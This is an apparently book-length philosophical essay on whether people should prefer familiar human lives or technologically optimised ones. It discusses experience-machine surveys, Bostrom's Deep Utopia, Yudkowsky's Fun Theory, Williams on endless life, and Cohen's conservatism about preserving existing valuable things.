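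De Brigard's results are less dramatic than some summaries suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the group whose alternative was prison, and Nozick had told readers not to compare the machine with a terrible life. The groups were also small, and with 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 30% and 70%. De Brigard also never gave his own students Nozick's original question, so nobody can say exactly how much his version changed the answers.

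The Monaco group is also a problem for hedonists. If a millionaire artist's life is more pleasant than an undergraduate's, both hedonists and people who value reality should leave the machine. Half the group chose to stay, and neither theory explains why. The difference between people's answers about joining and about leaving therefore weakens Nozick's inference, but it doesn't support hedonism.

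### How much weight people give to reality

Reversing the question makes the machine the status quo, which can bias people towards it. Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in both directions with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to say which life would be best for Boris from then on, ignoring the effects on anybody else. Of 77 students, about 55% chose the machine.

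That is a large change from the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine, but status quo bias need not account for all of it. *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides (Weijers, 2018), breaks the rise of about 40 points into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from the story added 16 points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12. The last 12 came from giving the stranger a past divided equally between machine and reality, the step that deals most directly with the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias could account for more than 12 points, but at least some of the original refusals had other causes. Weijers concluded in 2014 that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. With 77 people, 55% is statistically hard to distinguish from an even split.

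Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that someone can choose the machine for Boris and still think that reality matters. Suppose a person judges lives by their pleasure plus a bonus *r* for being real, and the machine offers *p* more pleasure than reality does. She will choose reality only if *r* is greater than *p*. Weijers made *p* large, so his result shows that *r* was smaller than *p* for about half his participants, but not whether it was zero.

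Rowland then set *p* to zero in a new version of the story, so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe flaw. But Rowland had also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose the real life said the choice made no difference.

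A better objection is that participants gave up nothing by choosing the real life. Even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should then choose the real life, in case she is wrong. Taken together, though, the two experiments suggest that most people give reality some weight and that many would trade it for enough pleasure.

Attachment to particular people may also explain some of these choices. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's participants were reluctant to lose their friends and surroundings, and that this reluctance was sensible rather than a bias. When Smith put a similar question to a more varied group from two countries, stressing that they would have to start a new life outside, 71% said they would stay in the machine.

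Weijers tested this idea in 2018 with Americans recruited online. He described a machine for one person, with enhanced copies of all their favourite people, and 42% of 140 participants said that entering would be best for them. Among another 101 people, who were told that their family and friends had all entered their own machines and were out of reach, 68% favoured entering. Weijers takes this to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the percentage of people who favour entering doesn't measure how much each of them values reality, and the results come from slides that have not been peer reviewed. Still, the 26-point difference is hard to explain if people wanted only contact with reality, because reality was equally available to both groups.

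Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, then imagines that every other human has gone, and asks whether you would rather stay in your real surroundings or enter a simulation of the people you knew. He expects most readers to choose the simulated people, but he did not test this. So for Teresa, an offer of a private paradise is very different from an offer to move somewhere virtual with her whole family, even if both involve a machine.

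### Pleasure without illusion

Most proposed optimised futures don't involve deception, so the most relevant experiments keep the extra pleasure and remove the fake world. Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but doesn't change their perception of the world. The share in favour rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The pill is closer to what Pearce proposes, but about half the participants still turned it down. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances, and so to feel sad at a funeral, for example.

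In 2021, K. Inglis described a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. This is the closest thing to a poll on hedonium, and the result is about as clear a rejection as surveys produce, provided the participants understood the scenario. Some may have pictured boredom or squalor, which her description ruled out. Her question was also about the whole world, so moral objections may have influenced the answers as much as views about well-being did.

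### How much of a good thing people want

The future could offer people much more than pleasure. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then several thousand more in 27, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. Average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did so for happiness.

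People also chose modest ideals when they could give any number. The average ideal IQ was about 123, a level that roughly one person in fifteen already reaches. The median participant wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally, and only to 120 if a magic pill guaranteed eternal youth. However, 29% wanted to live for ever with the pill, so participants were divided. If both groups got what they wanted, a large minority would live for millennia after most of their friends had chosen to die.

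People had lower ideals in places that Hornsey and colleagues classed as "holistic", meaning that traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism or Hinduism had shaped their culture. With eternal youth, the median ideal lifespan there was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. Figures for individual countries are less reliable. Between the first and second studies, Peru's median with eternal youth rose from 150 years to 500, while China's fell from about 200 to 120.

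Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, report a similar pattern for life satisfaction. They asked about 13,000 people in 49 countries how satisfied an ideal person would be, and only around 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale themselves but did not want to be happier. High ideal levels of satisfaction were more common in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

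These surveys seem to favour the familiar life, as does Karnofsky's finding that people rate the removal of hunger or violence far above any complete utopia. But neither study asked about experiences beyond the human range, so I don't think either tells us much about whether people would want them. The top of Hornsey and colleagues' happiness scale was "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who answered 75 might want to keep grief for a dead parent and still welcome joys ten times better than any she has known, but the scale gave her no way to say so. The diagram with the IQ question labelled 160 "exceptionally gifted" and showed nothing above it, which probably kept answers down.

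### What stated preferences can show

Many people who are asked these questions answer different ones. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might break down. Guido Löhr found failures of this kind among 39% of ordinary participants who chose reality, and among 46% of philosophers. One philosopher explained that he could not ignore his husband and son, and another that his girlfriend would be sad. These are good reasons to refuse the machine, but they concern other people, and Nozick had asked what would be best for oneself.

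People may also find it hard to want what they have never come across. Krys and colleagues found that people in happier countries also had higher ideals of happiness in both datasets they analysed (correlations of 0.68 and 0.83). High ideals might make people happier, but it seems at least as likely that people set their ideals a little above what they see around them. If so, people surveyed in a much happier world would report higher ideals. Karnofsky adds that the pace of change matters. Someone who lived through the last 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about modern life, and he thinks people are entitled to resist a very different world if they have not lived through the steps leading to it.

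The surveys are weak evidence about what is good, though somewhat better where answers stay the same when the wording changes. The best candidate so far for such a stable answer is the preference for reality when pleasure is equal, although this preference also requires the least sacrifice. The surveys have given little support to the claim that reality outweighs any amount of pleasure.

People may still decide for themselves whether to live in a machine, without first having to win an argument about hedonism. If Teresa refuses only because of status quo bias, her refusal still counts, and nobody may put her in the machine because 55% of students thought it would be best for Boris. Likewise, nobody may remove a person who learns that she has been in a machine all her life and wants to stay.

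Most people now choose reality over the experience machine, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this might reverse as virtual reality becomes more familiar. People might change their minds because they had learned what virtual lives contain, or only because they had grown used to them. To find out which, it would help to ask people who had spent years in a virtual world and then years outside it, and who still had friends in both.

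## Human goods when nothing needs to be done

Nozick objected to the experience machine partly because nobody inside it really does anything. Good enough technology would create a similar problem outside the machine. If Teresa unplugged and went home to Leeds, she might find that the buses drove themselves, that a machine taught her children better than any school had, and that nothing in the city would go worse if she did nothing all day. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) calls this condition "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort any longer.

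A future in which nothing needs to be done threatens the familiar life more than it threatens hedonium, because hedonium has no tasks to lose. Work is one of the familiar goods, and family and friendship consist partly of people doing things for one another that machines might do better.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In the first, shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, so Teresa no longer drives a bus but still has to cook, practise her part and keep fit. His remedy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, food, nature and conversation. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of such cultures. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* picks out two simpler examples from the book. One is retirement, and the other is the absence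 of child labour, which nobody thinks makes children's lives pointless.

Deep redundancy removes the need for any effort. Suppose Teresa swims to stay healthy. If tiny robots could condition her muscles while she sleeps, swimming would no longer improve her health. If she wanted to speak Italian, a machine could edit the language into her brain overnight, so she would not need an evening class. Someone who cared only about the result would lose nothing in either case. Teresa could still swim because she likes the water, but she would no longer have her health as a reason to go on a cold morning.

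Child-rearing is harder to hand over. Most parents would refuse to let a machine raise their children, even if it never lost its temper about homework and always knew what the children needed. If raising children were only a way of producing healthy, kind adults, parents ought to let the machine do it. But they may be right to refuse, because children also want their parents' attention and parents want to be the ones who give it, and a machine can't supply either. Yet a conscientious parent might feel bound to let the machine make the medical decisions, and then the decisions about schooling, because it would choose better. That parent would keep the relationship but lose much of the responsibility that now comes with it.

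### Bostrom's five defences

According to The Independent, Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* helpfully treats his answers as solutions for people with progressively stricter ideas about what counts as cheating.

He begins with pleasure. A walk in the woods at sunrise could combine the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity, and an afternoon walk could bring a different mixture. Technology could also supply the feeling that life is meaningful, as some drugs already do, so nobody in such a world would have to feel bored or empty. People who refuse the experience machine because they value reality will probably still object that these feelings would not fit the facts.

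The texture of experience is what a person perceives and understands, as distinct from how pleasant it is. An enhanced mind could appreciate art far beyond Shakespeare, or see for itself why a difficult theorem is true. Beauty and understanding would therefore still be worth having when nothing needs to be done. People who read Shakespeare now contribute nothing to the plays, so they wouldn't lose much if nobody needed them. However, some people want to do more than appreciate what already exists.

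Bostrom's third defence is autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake. The blogger Daniel S. Smith mentions sandcastles, birdwatching and witty banter among his suggestions, along with a friend of Bostrom's who writes papers on many topics and never seems bored. Astral Codex Ten imagines a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel. Nobody would accuse him of wireheading, or stimulating his brain's pleasure system directly. Teresa's choir would also be almost unaffected, since anyone in Leeds who wanted better singing could already play a recording.

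People who want a real possibility of failure need artificial purpose, which means adopting a goal that by definition requires their own effort. A machine could put Teresa on top of Everest, but it couldn't make her someone who had climbed there unaided. Climbers already choose not to take helicopters for this reason. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. After deep redundancy, nearly all striving would fit his definition.

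Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from athletes' genes and training exactly how much they would lift, a weightlifting final would mostly show who had missed training for something like a family funeral. If athletes' bodies were engineered, it would also be hard to say what counted as an unfair advantage. This is a good objection to contests meant to find the strongest human, but it matters less to amateurs, who only need an evenly matched opponent. People still play chess decades after computers became far better at it.

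The last defence is social and cultural entanglement. Some things count only if a particular person does them, such as making a gift by hand, caring for a loved one, fasting on a holy day, or remembering a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine could bake Teresa's sister a better cake, but it could not apologise to her on Teresa's behalf. Promises and forgiveness are similar. This is the only one of the five defences that preserves the good of being needed by someone, and it suits the familiar life especially well.

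People could also create such needs deliberately. One person might pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and even have a machine make her sad if the climb fails. The pledge gives the climber a purpose, because the climb now makes a real difference to someone's happiness. Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky and suggests that a footballer playing for a town that cares about the result would be more natural. The town cares about football anyway, whereas the pledge creates a need just so that someone can meet it.

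Another problem arises if people can also redesign their own minds, as in what Bostrom calls "plastic utopia". Teresa's son could remove his wish for her attention, and her sister could stop feeling hurt without receiving an apology. Social ties would then last only as long as people chose to keep the desires behind them. Perhaps most people would keep them, since they are among the desires people value most, but someone who wants others to need her would have to accept that they could choose not to.

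### What the defences leave out

Bostrom also asks whether such lives would be meaningful. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, part of a meaningful life is orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines can produce everything better, people fail this condition. Bostrom accepts that, but asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good things that exist, which a deep utopia would make easier. His own theory of meaning allows this.

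Hammerton replies that Bostrom identifies one plausible theory on which utopian lives are meaningful but doesn't defend it against its rivals. He also points out that rich experience can make up for a shortage of meaning only if the two can be weighed against each other, and Bostrom doesn't explain how to do this. This is a serious gap in the case for the optimised life, which depends on such trades. The case for the familiar life has much the same problem, because if Teresa turns down enormous pleasure to keep her responsibilities, she too is assuming something about how much they are worth compared with pleasure.

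On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks the question on behalf of people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies. The book contains little about honour, triumph over enemies, or having countless descendants, which people in other times and places have badly wanted. The same complaint applies to any list of familiar goods. For some people, a familiar life would include victory over a hated rival, but artificial purpose can give them only a rival who has agreed to play.

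Hanson is also more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in how someone like him would spend his time among them. He doubts that people like him would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. He may well be right about control, but the question was what to hope for if things go well. If the more capable creatures matter more, as he suggests, we have a reason to look beyond the familiar life, but we would still need to work out what those creatures should be like.

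Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom gives too little attention to another answer. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, so perhaps people could learn to live without it. That would solve the problem more simply than any of the five defences. However, a person who trained herself not to want to be useful might still have lost something, just as a person who stops missing her friends has still lost them.

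### Games and the end of useful work

The philosopher John Danaher gives games a larger role in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks paid work is bad for most people and welcomes its end, but he worries that machines will also take over the pursuit of knowledge and moral progress, and so cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology so that they can keep contributing. In a "virtual utopia", they stop trying to keep up and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, and he uses "virtual" to cover both ordinary chess clubs and computer simulations.

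The cyborg response would lead away from the familiar life, since people would have to change as fast as machines improved. The virtual response lets people remain human, but most of what they do no longer matters to anyone outside the game. Danaher's comparison therefore shows that people may have to choose between staying as they are and being useful to the world at large, a choice that the five defences can hide.

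Harvey Lederman, another philosopher, feels the loss more strongly. In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he grants that automation might bring plenty for everyone but still dreads a world where nobody needs to work. Scientists have reason to share his dread. A researcher whose machine has already proved every theorem within her reach can work through the proofs and enjoy their elegance, but she can't be the first to find them. The texture of experience replaces some of that, and a competition with sealed answers might replace a little more, but neither would let her discover something nobody knew.

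### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, had worked on the same problem in a series of posts in 2008 and 2009. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes the aim as keeping curiosity and the love of learning while preventing the boredom that greatly enhanced minds might feel once they ran out of challenges.

Yudkowsky starts with challenge in *High Challenge*, where he describes a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games are sometimes difficult, so programmers write software that helps with the hard parts, and eventually everyone stares at a screen showing "YOU WIN". He concludes that a good future would remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work. He also separates goals that are good to reach from goals that are good to pursue. Curing cancer is the first kind, so if an alien offered a cure for thirty dollars,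 people should take it, even if it spoiled twenty years of enjoyable research. Goals of this kind end once they are reached, so they cannot occupy a civilisation forever. A race is the second kind, and is worth running again provided that the other runners are real, the runner might lose, and she relies on her own skill and will.

This sounds like Bostrom's artificial purpose, but *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) warns that a challenge feels less real when there is a way around it, even to someone who never uses the shortcut. Bostrom's climbers and today's chess players suggest that people can tolerate such shortcuts. But a helicopter is expensive and has to be arranged in advance, while a machine that grants wishes would be available at every step of the climb, even the hardest.

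In a comment on *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky's post about new experience, one reader raised the problem for learning. If people could copy an insight directly from one brain to another, learning it that way would take no real effort, and working it out slowly while pretending that the fast way didn't exist would bring no real victory. Yudkowsky's *Building Weirdtopia* suggests a possible answer. It sketches a society that keeps science secret so that each person can make revolutionary discoveries that thousands of others have already made. Such a society would restore much of the pleasure of discovery, but only by withholding knowledge that some people might want or need.

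*Complex Novelty* is a reply to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which an uploaded man called Peer has software that changes his passions at random. He has mastered the biochemistry of the brain, written more than three hundred comic operas and proved new theorems. Now he delights in carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer will learn nothing from carving another.

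The difficulty is that learning leaves fewer new ideas to enjoy discovering. A person who solves her first Rubik's Cube discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that rearranges a few pieces and disturbs little else. A larger cube is less exciting because she already has those ideas. People who become more intelligent may not run out of fun sooner, even though they learn faster, because they can also attempt problems that were impossible for them before. Humans appear to have more kinds of fun than chimpanzees do. Yudkowsky argues that a mind could have more worthwhile problems than it had time for at its current size, even if the number of such problems grew much more slowly than the number it could represent, for example as *N*² instead of 2ᴺ for a mind of size *N*.

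Yudkowsky looks for support in a puzzle about simple computers. The "busy beaver" number for *N* is the longest time a computer with *N* internal states can run from a blank tape before it halts. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. No single program can work out all of them, which he takes as a hint that deep new insights never run out. He calls the argument suggestive rather than conclusive, and he admits that few people would want to study such machines forever. Endless novelty is useful to Teresa only if she cares about the new things.

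Yudkowsky also values novelty for its own sake. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he exempts breathing, because it supports everything else, and thinking, because it takes endlessly different forms, but he wants novelty in the activities between them. Replaying a video game level with slightly different colours would not count. An early commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to go on winning in the same way year after year. The challenge seems fair, since plenty of people take the same holiday every summer and are not obviously making a mistake.

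*31 Laws of Fun* adds that each person's life should get better and better, with some of the improvements coming as surprises. This is a demanding standard over very long lives. If Teresa's life became 1% better every year, it would be about 21,000 times as good after a thousand years. Gains could shrink over time instead, but they would eventually become too small to notice. A life worth 100 − 50/*t* in year *t* improves every year and never reaches 100, but by year 1,000 the annual gain is about 0.00005. Improvement that continues for ever and stays noticeable must therefore go beyond any fixed human limit. Yudkowsky accepts something like this. He wants people to become cleverer at a rate that lets them absorb what they have learned. But he would change their surroundings before their minds, and he prefers small changes to large ones, so the life he describes starts close to the familiar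 one and gradually leaves it.

Finally, he thinks that a good future should partly frighten us. Benjamin Franklin would be delighted by some parts of the present and disgusted by others, and *Eutopia is Scary* attributes some of his disgust to improvements since his time. A future that felt entirely comfortable to a visitor from today would probably just confirm what she already believed. This counts against a familiar life that keeps everything its designers find normal, since designers in Franklin's time might well have kept servants, duels and the authority of husbands over wives.

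Yudkowsky doesn't treat fright as a guide, since most possible changes make things worse and "I shock you therefore I'm right" is a bad argument. He tried inventing a world that offended him and came away half persuaded that society should abolish textbooks. He may have discovered something or just spent too long with the idea. At most, his argument is one more reason to distrust a bad first impression of a future.

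### Whether an endless life must become boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life could not be kept worthwhile. Danaher, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls Williams's paper on the subject the starting point for all later discussion. The paper, *The Makropulos Case*, is named after a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at the age of forty-two. Three hundred years later she is cold and bored, and she refuses another dose.

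Williams relies on what he calls categorical desires, which *Morality and the Human Condition 27* (2020) explains as desires that do not depend on already expecting to be alive. Teresa wants lunch if she is going to be alive at lunchtime, but she wants to live *so that* she can see her children grow up. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Categorical desires give a person her reasons to go on living.
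2. A person with a settled character has a limited supply of them, and in endless time she would satisfy them all or lose interest.
3. If her character stays the same, she will then have nothing left to live for, and her life will be intolerably boring.
4. If her character changes enough to supply new desires, the later life will not be one that she now has reason to want for herself.

An endless life therefore becomes either boring or no longer one's own. Williams still thought that dying is usually bad for the person who dies, because it frustrates her categorical desires.

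Elina is a poor test of the second premise because she has to hide her age and everyone she loves dies while she stays forty-two. If her sister and friends had taken the elixir too, she might have been less cold. It also seems unlikely that every kind of person would eventually run out of interests. Someone who loves only a few grand projects is more likely to do so than someone who is curious about other people, because people keep changing.

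The best-known reply to Williams is John Martin Fischer's *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*. Fischer grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that one can, but argues that others, including good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable if a person spaces them out. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) similarly argues that Williams assumes people need new experiences to avoid boredom, which is far from clear.

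Bostrom draws the same contrast. Shakespeare might stop being interesting after some decades of study, while a cup of tea could be as good on someone's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier. He makes it her 162,330th cup, one more than the number of Peer's table legs, presumably to tease readers who found the table legs horrifying.

If the world contains a million insights that Teresa could enjoy, and she has one every day, she will run out in about 2,700 years. Pleasures that become fresh again after a break never run out. One of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested that eating strawberries every six months might stay enjoyable indefinitely. With 183 pleasures that each take six months to recover, Teresa could have a fresh one every day for as long as she lived.

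But Williams could answer that few people live for their next cup of tea. The desire for tea may be conditional, a desire for something pleasant if one is going to be alive anyway, and his first premise concerns reasons to be alive at all. Fischer's list withstands this objection better than Bostrom's tea. Music and prayer can be the centre of a life, and friends can keep having breakfast together without exhausting the friendship. Still, the reply to Williams works best for people who can be content without large new projects, and it is hard to know in advance who they are.

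Bostrom compares a life that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns within fixed rules. He also suggests that people who had run out of great art could adjust their standards and learn to notice finer differences. Yudkowsky would probably see this as the video game with new colours. A familiar life could last a very long time if Bostrom is right, but if Yudkowsky is, Teresa would eventually have to become a larger mind or be bored, unless she forgot what she had already done. Williams would then ask whether that larger mind was still hers, although she has changed a great deal since she was fourteen and presumably doesn't regret having grown up. None of this is a reason to limit her to eighty years, because if she may stop when she likes, she can find out how long her own interests last.

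### Hardship that people choose

Some people would find all these games too safe. One proposal for better stakes is a community that lives roughly as hunter-gatherers did. If its members prepare badly for winter and the food runs out, some of them "die", which means they go to a land of the ancestors, a real place that the others can't simply visit. With hard work, the others may win a brief conversation with someone they failed to feed three winters ago, or even bring her back.

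This can seem like a role-playing game, and the community's defenders concede that something is lost when the stakes are artificial. But they argue that real hardship was never well suited to people. A medieval peasant whose child died of smallpox faced a challenge he would not have chosen and could not have met.

The stakes in the winter community seem more real than the objection allows. Losing a friend for three years is a real loss, and people now work hard to avoid much smaller losses. Storing grain does decide whether she stays. The rule that sends her away is artificial, because somebody could feed her without giving anything up and has agreed not to. The members have to trust that this agreement will hold. If anyone who begs hard enough gets a meal, they no longer need to prepare for winter.

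It also matters whether the members know what "death" means there. Members who know can be sad and worried without despairing, and they have consented to the risk. If they don't know, their terror is genuine, and whoever runs the place is deceiving them much as the experience machine deceives its users. A third version would let people really die. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse gets no rescue. Astral Codex Ten praises this idea above anything else in the book, but asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that she has changed her mind. If rescuers come, the risk was never quite real. If they don't, they let someone die who is begging to live, when they could save her at no loss to themselves. A safe word agreed beforehand would handle most cases, but someone would still have to decide whether to allow zones without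 one.

Yudkowsky's essay "Serious Stories" discusses how much pain a good life should contain, but the winter community also raises the question of who chooses that pain. Its founders chose hunger and separation, and could presumably leave, but a child born there did not choose this life. She may lose her father to a bad harvest before she is old enough to be asked.

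## Reasons to preserve existing ways of life

A child born in the winter community will probably come to love it anyway. Few people choose their way of life from a range of options, and most grow attached to the one they were given. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this attachment was often justified, though a designer who could offer something better might see it as a mere obstacle. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen, a socialist, held that justice always outweighs this bias, so he was not defending everything that exists.

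### Cohen's argument

Suppose Michelangelo carved his *David* from a material so rare that he could make a more beautiful *Eve* only by destroying *David* and reusing the material. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) use this case in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* to explain Cohen's view. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better, and there is no risk that the work will go wrong. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should let Michelangelo go ahead. Cohen thinks that such a person treats *David* as a container for beauty, replaceable by any container that holds more. He thinks that valuing *David* properly means caring about that particular statue, which gives us a reason to keep it.

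The reason can lose to other reasons. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, sets out the condition for replacing an existing thing *x* with a better thing *y*:

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Here *x* and *y* are the values of the two things, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets because it exists. If *David* is worth 100 and its extra weight is 20, an *Eve* worth 115 would not justify the exchange, but an *Eve* worth 125 would. Cohen thinks we should regret losing *David* even when the exchange is justified.

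Cohen does not explain how to work out Δ(*x*), though much depends on it. His principle is a much better defence against modest improvements than against enormous ones. A defender of the optimised life can accept the whole principle and answer that the gains on offer outweigh Δ(*x*). If life in Utopia is as much better than ours as Bostrom claims in his letter, an extra weight of 20, or even 2,000, will not justify keeping the familiar life.

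### Particular value and personal value

Cohen gives two main reasons for the bias. The first is what he calls particular value. *David*, for example, is worth caring about as the particular valuable thing it is, whoever is doing the caring. The second is personal value, which depends on someone's relationship to the thing. A woman may keep her cheap wedding dress even though she could now afford a much finer one, because she was married in the cheap one. Often both reasons apply. Pugh and colleagues imagine a friend offering to replace a family's arthritic old dog, Jessie, with a livelier puppy. The family would have reason to keep Jessie even if the puppy would make a better pet.

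The two kinds of value are hard to separate. Suppose there was enough material for both statues, but as soon as Michelangelo finishes *Eve* he wants to destroy it to make something better still. Pugh and colleagues find this much easier to accept than destroying *David*. *Eve* exists and is beautiful, but it has no history of people admiring it. They conclude that most of the force of Cohen's examples comes from shared history, and that existence alone adds little. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of these examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. On that view, *David* may be worth more than *Eve*, and we can justify keeping it without any bias towards existing things.

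This dispute matters less for existing ways of life than for statues. Most ways of life are old, and their members share a long history, so either explanation would give a reason to preserve them.

### Individual things and kinds of thing

*David* and Jessie are individuals, whereas many people share a way of life. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) applies Cohen's principle to "things" in a wide sense that includes practices, traditions, cultures and institutions. Cohen himself applied it to his Oxford college, All Souls. He did not want it turned into a more productive research institute if it would then no longer be All Souls, though he allowed that it could change a good deal and still be what it was.

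Cohen also applied the principle to human nature. Even if genetic engineers could eliminate envy, he would not want them to remove all our bad features, partly because those features are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish. He adds that we also have reason to preserve human beings because they are us.

This argument is attractive partly because it does not require human nature to be especially good. Evolution might easily have produced something else, and people would then have had the same reason to preserve that. But Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular humans clearly exist, and it is uncertain whether "humanity" is a further thing with a claim to preservation. If only individuals count, Cohen's argument applies to altering Teresa but not to altering people who have yet to be conceived. Cohen was willing to extend his principle to things that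 will exist later, but this helps only if their existence doesn't depend on the decision at hand. Here it does, because the designers are deciding whether future people will have an unaltered human nature.

The case for preserving a way of life is stronger than the case for preserving human nature. A fishing culture, for example, has boats, songs, a harbour and members who learned from earlier members, so people can identify what they want to keep. The culture can also disappear even if all its members survive.

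### Three futures for a village

Suppose Teresa's grandmother came from a village of 400 people in the Yorkshire Dales, with a few dialect words of its own, a brass band and a show every August. Suppose also that designers know how to create people who would be much happier living another way.

The designers could replace the villagers. Evicting or killing them would be wrong for reasons unrelated to Cohen's, so suppose instead that the remaining villagers are old and childless, and that families from elsewhere would gladly join the band. The designers give each empty house to one of their happier newcomers, who have no interest in the band or the show. Nobody suffers, and the valley contains more happiness than before. Cohen's reason counts against this plan, which lets a valuable thing disappear in order to replace it with a better one. A large enough gain could still justify the plan.

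The villagers could also decide to change. All Souls has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls, but Pugh and colleagues suggest that a glass tower in its main quadrangle would compromise it. Cohen's principle similarly leaves the villagers free to live for 300 years or to bring in machines that do the farm work. It counts against a change that would end the village's way of life, even if everyone agreed to it, such as adopting a new kind of mind that can't stand brass bands. This is a reason for the villagers to consider when they decide, but it gives outsiders no right to stop them.

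Finally, the designers could leave the village alone and start the happier community in the next valley. This destroys nothing, so Cohen's reason does not count against it. The village may still be in danger if all its young people move there. Cohen thought that his principle sometimes requires people to preserve things as well as refrain from destroying them, so the founders might have reason to help keep the village school open, though they could not make anyone stay.

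With plenty of room, then, Cohen's reason is no objection to creating optimised lives. It is an objection to making them out of Yorkshire.

Bader finds a deeper problem in the first plan. Once the newcomers have moved in, their way of life also gains whatever extra value existence brings. Anyone who opposed the replacement beforehand should then apparently be glad of it, or at least not regret it. The order of events can also matter in odd ways. Suppose the village is worth 100, two possible replacements are worth 115 and 130, and whichever community exists counts for an extra 20. The village then counts for 120, so the designers may replace it with the second community but not the first. If they wrongly choose the first, it counts for 135 once it exists, so they should not replace it with the second.

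Bader infers that assigning extra value to existing things is the wrong way to protect them, and prefers the idea that they have a status people must respect. This avoids having to count that extra value, but leaves open how much improvement would justify overriding that respect.

Cohen's principle also permits more enhancement than its name suggests. Ageing destroys people's hearing, memory and strength, so a drug that prevents it preserves valuable things that already exist. Pugh and colleagues imagine a husband who takes a drug to reduce the envy that is ruining his marriage. He gives up one existing thing to save another that matters far more to him. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher goes further, arguing from Cohen's premises that people may need enhancement to maintain their present values as technology advances. Teresa could therefore accept Cohen's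 argument and still want centuries of good health, partly to keep singing alto.

### Staying in touch with human goods

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Nicholas Agar argues from what is good for the person being enhanced. He defends moderate enhancement, which improves people's capacities within or somewhat beyond the present human range, and opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He denies that a larger improvement is always worth more to the person who receives it, because much of what people value depends on human abilities and limits. Teresa can watch a champion run a marathon and imagine something of what it is like from her own efforts to catch a train. She could not do this with a runner who finished in four minutes, and if she could run that fast herself, she might no longer care about marathons. Radical enhancement would cut her off in the same way from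 much of what now makes her life worth living.

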